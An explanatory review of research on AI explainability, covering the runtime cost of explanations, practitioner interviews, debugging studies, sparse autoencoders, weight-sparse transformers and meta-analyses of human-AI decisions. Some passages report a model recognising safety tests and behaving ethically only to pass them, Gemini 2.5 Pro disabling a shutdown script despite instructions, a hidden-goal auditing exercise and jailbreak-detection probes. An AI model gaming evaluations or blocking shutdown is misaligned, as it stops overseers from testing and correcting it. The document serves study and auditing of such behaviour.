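Some systems have only milliseconds to act. Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, added explanations to an experimental 5G network in which an AI model predicted a phone's download speed. Software that controls a mobile network on the basis of such predictions typically has 10 to 100 milliseconds for each round of decisions. They compared three kinds of explanation:

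| | Explanation time | Total time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | none | 5.3 ms |
| Attention weights | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Attention weights and integrated gradients | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms |
| SHAP with 16 samples | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms |

Integrated gradients, a feature attribution method, measures how strongly the output responds to each input at several points between a neutral input and the real one. It was also the most faithful of the three methods in Basaran and Dressler's test, which checked how well a simple formula built from the attributions reproduced the model's predictions for similar inputs. It was more faithful than SHAP in 99 percent of the time periods they compared and more faithful than attention weights in 93 percent. Their results conflict on whether SHAP or attention weights were more faithful. They timed SHAP outside the running network, so its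 total time is an estimate.

The totals in the table assume that the network waits for the explanation before acting. It probably doesn't need to, since nobody can read an explanation in eight milliseconds. The software could act immediately and save the explanation for an engineer to read later. The explanation would then use processor time without delaying the action. Use of the graphics processor rose from about 63 percent without explanations to 73 percent with integrated gradients, and Basaran and Dressler expected 86 percent with SHAP.

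Small devices take longer to produce explanations. In *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, Singh and Roy (2026) report that explanations took an average of 127 milliseconds when each device produced its own, in tests that included Raspberry Pi computers. Their system, which often reused a stored explanation of a similar case, took 42 milliseconds.

### Paying for explanations in advance

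Developers can also do most of the computing beforehand. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to produce an explanation in the same run as its prediction, which took about 0.39 milliseconds per picture. Kernel SHAP with 500 samples took 257 milliseconds. But the classifier had to learn from examples, and producing Kernel SHAP explanations for 1.28 million training pictures takes an estimated 91.4 hours on one graphics processor. Training takes another 9.0 hours. The work pays off only after:

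100.4 hours ÷ 0.2566 seconds saved per explanation ≈ 1.41 million explanations

Most of this computing time is unavoidable with this approach. The classifier was trained on 1.28 million Kernel SHAP explanations, so it has to replace at least that many before it saves any time.

Yoshikawa and colleagues spread the computing time over ten other image-recognition tasks. They trained one network with explanations and one without, subtracted the second network's internal numbers from the first's, and added the difference to networks that could only predict. Adding it took under a second per network and let each one explain its predictions. Average accuracy fell only from 89.0 to 88.6 percent. Divided among the ten tasks, the computing time is equivalent to about 141,000 explanations per task, or 1.6 days' worth at one picture per second.

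The faster, built-in explanations don't seem to be less faithful. The researchers masked the patches that each explanation ranked as important and measured the effect on the network's prediction. The built-in explanations did at least as well as Kernel SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons. The difference in speed may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers ran their own classifier on batches of pictures and Kernel SHAP on one picture at a time.

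Kernel SHAP takes 257 milliseconds per explanation, so a bank with 1,000 loan applications a day would need only about four minutes of computing a day to explain them all. At that volume, the bank would take almost four years to reach 1.41 million explanations. For decisions of this kind, computing time is a poor argument against explanations. It becomes a serious argument when a system handles millions of cases or has to respond immediately, and perhaps also when the explanation tool itself needs expensive training, as sparse autoencoders for language models do.

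### The work of making explanations usable

Timings like these leave out the people who build the system. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, at banks, AI vendors, consultancies and similar firms, most of them European. They ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with regulations, cost and speed by importance, and explained their ranking. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Many ranked cost and speed lower, as practical limits on what they could build.

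The interviewees disagreed about speed, mostly because they had different users in mind. One project manager at a bank was happy to wait overnight for work that wasn't tied to live transactions: "We would press a button in the evening and come in the morning." Another at the same bank warned that, for everyday work, nobody would use a model that took an hour.

Opinions on cost differed with the scale of the work. The manager who was happy to wait said that his team had no major costs from running explanations. A manager at another bank, which used AI on a larger scale, said that staff there closely monitored the number of calls to the model. A developer said that counterfactual explanations in particular take a lot of computing for large models. The software may have to try many altered applications and run the model again for each one.

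Some of the most concrete evidence of extra work comes from a developer who showed SHAP charts to a bank's business team. The team was used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models and didn't understand the charts, so he had to convert them by hand into categories based on whether an input's effect was linear, inverse or more complex. Another interviewee described using language models to put Shapley values into plain words, and a third stressed that people have to keep checking such output manually. Measuring the milliseconds needed to compute each explanation leaves out all this work, and the bank may have to repeat some of it whenever it retrains the model.

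There is less evidence on maintenance. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research on "hidden technical debt", the maintenance and integration work that builds up after a machine-learning system is launched quickly. That research covers machine learning in general, and they quote no interviewee on the cost of maintaining explanations. One interviewee did say that companies tend to ignore expenses while a technology is fashionable and start counting them later.

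Banks have to do some of this work. An interviewee who certifies AI systems said that a financial system would not be approved if nobody could explain it. Evite and colleagues also cite earlier research in which organisations worried that more complex models would make approval long and costly. Both sides of the accuracy dispute accept that interpretable models take longer to build, but such a model might still reach customers sooner if it is approved faster.

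The study has not been peer-reviewed, and it collected practitioners' opinions rather than timesheets or accounts. It shows where practitioners notice explanations taking time or money, but not how much of either they spend.

### Do explanations speed up debugging?

Developers might get this time back if explanations helped them find faults faster. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most of the explanation tools companies used helped machine-learning engineers debug models, while few served the people affected by the models' decisions.

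Understanding how a model works sometimes helps developers catch errors, as Rudin's analysts did in their models of New York's electrical grid. But those models were interpretable, whereas a developer with a black box also has to understand the explanation tool.

Many developers don't understand the tools they use to explain models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two popular tools, SHAP and a generalised additive model with charts of its curves. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The additive model's charts faithfully show its calculations, so professionals can misread even a faithful explanation.

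Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, tested fault-finding more directly by planting two faults in a standard dataset of California house prices. He replaced the income figure in a quarter of the records with high house values, and swapped the names of two inputs, longitude and number of households. The model then appeared to rely heavily on latitude and hardly at all on longitude, which should look odd on reflection.

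Weber asked 21 people, 14 of them computer science students and the rest professionals, to check whether the system worked as intended. They used SHAP and LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. The participants said they understood the model well and found the explanations plausible. Yet only two of them found one of the faults using SHAP, and only one found a fault using LIME.

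This discouraging result doesn't show that explanations are useless for debugging. Weber had no comparison group without explanations, and such a group might have found nothing. Most of his participants were also inexperienced. In his separate survey of 17 people, half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit for finding faults, while the less experienced ranged from uncertain to sceptical. Weber suggests that experienced developers may already suspect a particular problem and use the explanation to confirm it.

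Adebayo and colleagues provide better evidence for such a distinction in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models to rely on a misleading clue planted in the training pictures, then tested whether explanations would reveal the clue to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanations they tested were ineffective at this, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some feature attributions also indicated that a model relied on a misleading clue when it didn't. Such false alarms waste development time because someone has to investigate them.

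Tolay carried out one such investigation on an XGBoost attack detector. XGBoost's own scores of how important each input is to the model as a whole were heavily concentrated on a single input, called Number, which might have meant that something in the data revealed the answer. The scores alone couldn't show whether the model needed Number, so Tolay retrained it without that input and found that its performance hardly changed. This model trains in 35 seconds, but for a large neural network, checking each suspicion that an explanation raises could take days.

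No controlled experiment seems to have measured whether explanations make development faster. To test this, researchers would need to give the same faulty model to two groups of similarly skilled developers, and explanation tools to only one group. They would have to record how long each group took to find and fix the faults, including time spent on false alarms and learning the tools. Without such an experiment, a company can't tell whether explanations will save its developers more time than they take.

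## Do interpretability tools for language models repay their cost?

Tools that explain language models can be very large neural networks, and so far they have rarely been worth the resources they take when a simpler method could do the same job. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known of these tools, are usually worse at detecting or controlling something researchers already have in mind than methods that need less computing. They have done better at revealing things researchers hadn't thought to look for. OpenAI has also trained small language models that are much easier to understand, but these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability.

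Both approaches belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs from the numbers inside it. The explanations they produce are mainly for developers and auditors, and a loan applicant would get little from them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation, which might contain 4,096 numbers in a fairly small model. Reading these numbers one at a time doesn't help much, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the model represents many more concepts than the list has numbers, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

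A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. It then rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero features. When the bank's language model processes a statement that an applicant missed a payment, perhaps a few dozen features are active, and ideally one of them responds only to late payments.

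Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as two equations:

z = ReLU( W_enc × (x − b_pre) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec × z + b_pre

Here x is the activation, z is the list of features and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_pre and b_enc are lists of constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible:

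loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the features in z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. If λ is too small, so many features are active that the list of them is no easier to read than the activation. If λ is too large, the reconstruction loses information.

An invented activation of two numbers, x = (3, 4), shows what the penalty does. Suppose three features add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) to the reconstruction for each unit of strength. The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, or by setting only the third to 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If the model represents late payments as (0.6, 0.8), the researcher can now tell from one number how strongly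 the activation represents them.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly.

This training produces features without labels, so researchers usually give another language model texts that strongly activate a feature and ask it to label the feature. These labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that responded to Italian subjects almost without error but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

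The long list of features makes the autoencoder large. With activations of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 features, the two tables contain:

2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 1.07 billion weights

That is more than an eighth the size of a language model with 8 billion weights, and it covers only one layer. Larger language models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. Some of this training can be wasted, because some features stop activating during training and never recover. In their tests, this happened to as many as 90 percent of features without countermeasures, but to only 7 percent in the GPT-4 autoencoder.

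### When it affects the model's performance

Like other post hoc tools, an autoencoder does not reduce a language model's accuracy if a researcher runs it alongside the model and only reads the features. The model's answers get worse only if the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation, because the later layers then lose whatever the autoencoder failed to preserve.

Gao and colleagues made this replacement in GPT-4 to find out how much the features missed. With the replacement in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computing. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on a more common measure, but that measure compares the reconstruction with an activation of all zeros, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. A researcher who reads only the features therefore misses a good deal of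 what GPT-4 uses.

### Tests against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well autoencoders detect whether a text involves a given concept and how well they steer a model, which means changing its activations as it writes so that the concept appears in its answer. The tests used 500 concepts and two of Google's small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it.

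One of the rival methods needs hardly any machinery. It takes 72 texts with the concept and 72 without, runs the model on all of them, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The method detects the concept in a new text by multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in w and adding the products. It steers the model by adding a multiple of w to the activation. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

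| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training of the model (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score, also from 0 to 2, is low if any of the three is low. LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute and adjusts a small number of added weights.

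Much of the autoencoder's weakness in detection came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the examples to find the best feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a researcher who has those examples could do slightly better by subtracting the averages. Counting words did almost as well as the best feature, partly because texts written by a language model use distinctive words. For steering, choosing the feature with examples didn't help, and prompting the model worked far better than any change to its activations.

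In *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that autoencoders can steer nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark when researchers select and label the features with a supervised procedure. This suggests that the features were better than the labels Wu and colleagues had to work with. But supervision gives up some of the autoencoder's main attraction, which is that nobody has to supply the concepts. LoRA itself was also well behind prompting in the original comparison.

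Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that should favour the autoencoder. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation, while an autoencoder probe uses a limited number of features, often 16 or 128. If those features represent clean concepts, the autoencoder probe should be more reliable when examples are few, one answer is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test texts differ from the training texts.

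A researcher who tries enough autoencoders will eventually find one that beats other methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task before seeing the test results. They picked whichever did best on separate validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plentiful data, they picked autoencoder probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having them available made the average result slightly worse. It also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or some answers were rare. Wrong labels and changed texts would have made the validation data misleading, so in those cases they compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, and found that the autoencoder probes did no better.

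A readable label can hide a feature's limitations. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who relied on the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

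The autoencoder's results also depended on how strong the competing methods were. At first, autoencoder probes beat the other methods on 2.2 percent of tasks. When they could use the whole text instead of just its last token, that rose to 19.6 percent. Then the researchers built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, and the figure fell to 8.7 percent. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but promising results disappeared whenever they found a strong enough baseline.

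In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task that matters more for safety. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, although the team had predicted they would do better.

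The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. These probes scored 0.048 lower on the new examples than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded information about harmful intent. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations recovered only a little of this loss.

Google DeepMind's team then cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders, although an earlier progress update had named scaling them up and studying them as the team's two main goals. Besides their own experiment, Smith and colleagues cited Wu and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge as reasons for the decision. This evidence is less independent than it looks, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one with 113 tasks. "Harmful intent"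 may also be a loose mixture of many concepts. Even a perfect autoencoder would then have no single feature for it, and the DeepMind result would not necessarily count against the method.

More recent work questions the evidence that the features mean anything in the first place. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built autoencoders in which they forced either the features' directions or the pattern of which features were active to be random. These should have been much worse than properly trained ones, but the usual tests hardly separated them:

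| | Randomised | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A trained autoencoder may still have found real concepts, but a high score on these tests is poor evidence that it has. A company paying for the training would want better evidence.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

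Probes and averages need labelled examples, so somebody must already know which concept to look for. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks of this kind, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. An auditor at the bank, for instance, can collect applications that mention race and train a probe on them. She can't do this for a bias that hasn't occurred to her, but she could go through the autoencoder's features most active when the model refuses a loan.

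The DeepMind team had a similar experience while preparing its own data. One of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final test. The linear probe also benefited from that cleaning, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed.

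Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset for telling human writing from AI writing, a feature that responded to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another feature exposed wrong labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then showed that an ordinary classifier could reveal both problems. To find the punctuation problem, they ran a classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at what it responded to most.

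By then, however, the researchers knew what they would find, because in both cases they had used the autoencoder first. Knowing about a fault makes it easier to find again. A fair comparison would give the same flawed dataset to two teams with different tools and tell neither what was wrong.

The cost of an autoencoder is also easier to justify when it is used for discovery, because many people can share it. Researchers have published sets of autoencoders for several open models, with labels that anyone can browse. Smith and colleagues point out that when the fault is in the data, the autoencoder can come from a different model than the one under development. The bank could examine its loan files with a small open model and a free autoencoder, then use what it learned to train another model.

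Discovery matters most in audits of a model before release. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. The post lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, along with discovering that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

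The same post describes an audit in which a much simpler tool was enough. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented being under test, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

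This was an important result for interpretability because behavioural tests had stopped working, and changing the model's internals partly repaired them. It was less encouraging for the autoencoder, because once the auditors suspected that the model could recognise tests, they knew which concept to look for and could locate it with two prompts instead.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried training a language model to be interpretable from the start, instead of adding a post hoc tool such as an autoencoder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes training transformers, the usual type of network for language models, with nearly all their weights set to zero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, so a person can follow the connections.

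Training begins with an ordinary network. After each update, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in every table and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights, and in the sparsest models only about one in a thousand is nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connected units, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze all the other units at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

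The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, a component called an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the closing mark belongs. Disabling only the few units in a circuit made the model much worse at the task, which is far stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful than a plausible label on a feature.

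They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The explanations take a lot of work, though. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. For more complex tasks, some units still have several functions.

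According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They expect to reduce this, but they doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones or match the most capable models.

They also measured the kind of trade-off that Rudin disputes for simpler prediction tasks. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and the language models people use have billions.

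To avoid this cost, Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained it alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with small translators called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These are preliminary results on tiny models, but a sparse model trained only on one narrow subject, such as deception, might be affordable even when a full sparse copy of a large model is not.

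Later work has added evidence that people can read these models, but it has not made the models cheaper. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. The ordinary models in its comparison were also small, and one of them, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million weights.

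### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

After being disappointed by sparse autoencoders, DeepMind's team decided that it had been measuring the wrong thing. It had spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits that nobody knew how useful a given reduction was. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but wasn't realistic, and reducing the error without eliminating it doesn't show what the autoencoder can be used for.

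The post proposes that researchers choose a concrete task that stands in for a goal they care about and whose success they can measure. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. It recommends starting with the methods that take the least effort and building something complicated only if those fail. The team also sees no sign that inherently interpretable language models will become cheap enough to replace the most capable ones.

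Its example of a simple method concerns Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving maths problems in an experiment, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was merely confused about which instruction took priority. Because a chain of thought can be unfaithful, they tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that the shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time, and the researchers had not needed to examine its activations.

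Some researchers think this standard will discourage important work. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asks whether Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that part of the field should pursue it. But the team thinks too many researchers will choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

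*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay from 2026, objects to comparing interpretability research with methods that have less overhead. Interpretability research needs access to a model's internals and tools to analyse them, and must then outperform methods that need neither. The essay argues that the research that survives is whatever outperforms those methods, which may not be the research that produces understanding.

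For a company deciding whether to buy or build such a tool, the comparison is fair, because the overhead costs money and a cheaper method that works as well is better. The objection is stronger for research, because a method that loses today can still lead to a better one. But a test of usefulness can also take understanding into account. DeepMind's team accepts a correct prediction as a result, including when someone uses an explanation to design an input that fools the model. OpenAI's long lists of brackets meet that standard, because an explanation from a small and very expensive model was used to correctly predict a mistake that ordinary models also make.

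## Do explanations help people decide better than the AI's answer alone?

On average, people who see an AI's answer with an explanation decide only slightly better than people who see the answer alone. In the most carefully run studies, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. But a few experiments have found large gains. Factory workers caught more faulty circuit boards when a heatmap showed them where to look, and students answered many more law-school admission questions correctly when they saw a language model's explanations.

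### Pooled results

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of experiments from nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people performed better with AI predictions and explanations than with no AI support, but that adding explanations to the predictions had no effect.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, had three times as many articles to work with, 27 in all, reporting 33 studies. He measured the share of correct decisions on classification tasks. He used only studies that put different people in each condition, because someone who has already worked with explanations may carry over what they learned. To combine tasks of different difficulty, he expressed each result as a standardised mean difference:

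SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) ÷ standard deviation of people's accuracy

The standard deviation measures how widely accuracy varies from person to person. Suppose loan officers who see only the AI's answer are right 75 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An SMD of 0.09 would then raise their accuracy to 75.9 percent, which is less than one extra correct decision per hundred. These are the pooled results:

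| AI answer with explanation, compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI answer alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The two rows draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong. Still, most of the improvement clearly comes from the AI's answer.

The true benefit may be even smaller than the second row shows. Haag rated every study for risk of bias, using a standard checklist for randomised trials. A study gets a worse rating if, for example, its researchers don't explain how they assigned people to groups, or if they drop participants afterwards. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in the 17 studies he rated as low risk, 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four he rated as high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07,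 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and is no longer statistically significant.

There are only four of these studies, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, such as their tasks. The steady rise across the three ratings also did not appear in Haag's earlier and smaller meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024). There, the middle group had the lowest figure, −0.02, and only the high-risk studies stood out. The overall estimate was also 0.09, from 16 studies, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. Doubling the number of studies has therefore made the estimate more precise but no larger.

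An average near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some experiments and do harm in others. Haag's results fit the first reading better. About half of the variation between results was more than chance would produce, but that share fell to 15 percent when he removed five unusual results, and the average hardly changed.

The type of explanation didn't account for the differences either. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02. Gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. If feature attributions don't help a bank's loan officers, the bank has no good reason to expect that counterfactuals will.

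### When agreeing with the AI is enough

Some of the earlier enthusiasm for explanations came from experiments in which the AI was much better at the task than the people. Bansal and colleagues looked at eight such studies. People did better with an explained AI than on their own, but in every case the AI would have done better still without them. Three examples:

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
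|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% |

In these conditions even a useless explanation can raise accuracy, as long as it persuades people to agree with the AI. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to the AI's answer in a share s of their disagreements with it, whether or not the AI is right. A switch helps when only the AI was right and hurts when only the person was right. The cases where both were right cancel out, so if p is the AI's accuracy and h the person's, the result is:

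change in accuracy = s × (p − h)

For the fake reviews, if people switched to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, their accuracy would rise by ½ × (87.0 − 51.1) ≈ 18 percentage points, even if the explanation were nonsense. If the AI and the person were equally accurate, switching would not raise accuracy, because each switch would be as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one.

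Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87 percent on beer reviews, 85 percent on book reviews and 67 percent on the LSAT. The researchers also paid a bonus to anyone who scored above 90 percent on the reviews, a score nobody could reach by copying the AI.

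The study tested whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. The pairs did better on all three tasks, with or without explanations. On the beer reviews, the AI scored 84 percent and unaided people scored 82 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent. Adding an explanation gave 88 percent, and the one-point difference could be chance.

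This net change was small on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few of them, participants learned to rely on the AI less.

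To test whether better explanations would help, the researchers had a person write some. These did no better than the automatic ones. The researchers also tried "adaptive" explanations, which gave reasons for the two most likely answers when the AI's confidence was low and for only one when it was high. People became less willing to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

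The comparison group in these experiments saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, so explanations might still improve on the answer alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested this on a two-choice task with real-world data, comparing no AI, predictions alone and predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

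### Learning from feedback

Most experiments of this kind give people little chance to learn when an AI can be trusted. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this makes the evidence look worse than it should. They re-examined the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which had found that people and AI together usually do worse than whichever is better alone, and that neither explanations nor confidence scores changed this.

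Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer as they went along. Berger and colleagues compared the 98 results obtained with this feedback to the other 272. They measured what they call synergy, the standardised difference in performance between the person and AI together and the better of the two alone. A negative number means that one of them would have done better alone. The brackets give 95 percent credible intervals, the range in which the true value probably lies under their statistical model.

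| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Only −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The two figures in the bottom row differ by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, so feedback is probably associated with better results when people have explanations. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out, case by case, how reliable the AI is.

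That is plausible, but their data can't establish it. Synergy means that a team outperforms both its members, which can happen without any help from the explanation. Only four of the ten feedback studies tested explanations, and in two of them, the study by Bansal and colleagues and *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, the explanations added nothing to the AI's answer. The study by Bansal and colleagues also used an AI no better than its users, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other differences between the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the result held. But none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and the researchers say stronger conclusions will need experiments that do.

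Feedback would also be hard to arrange at the bank, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

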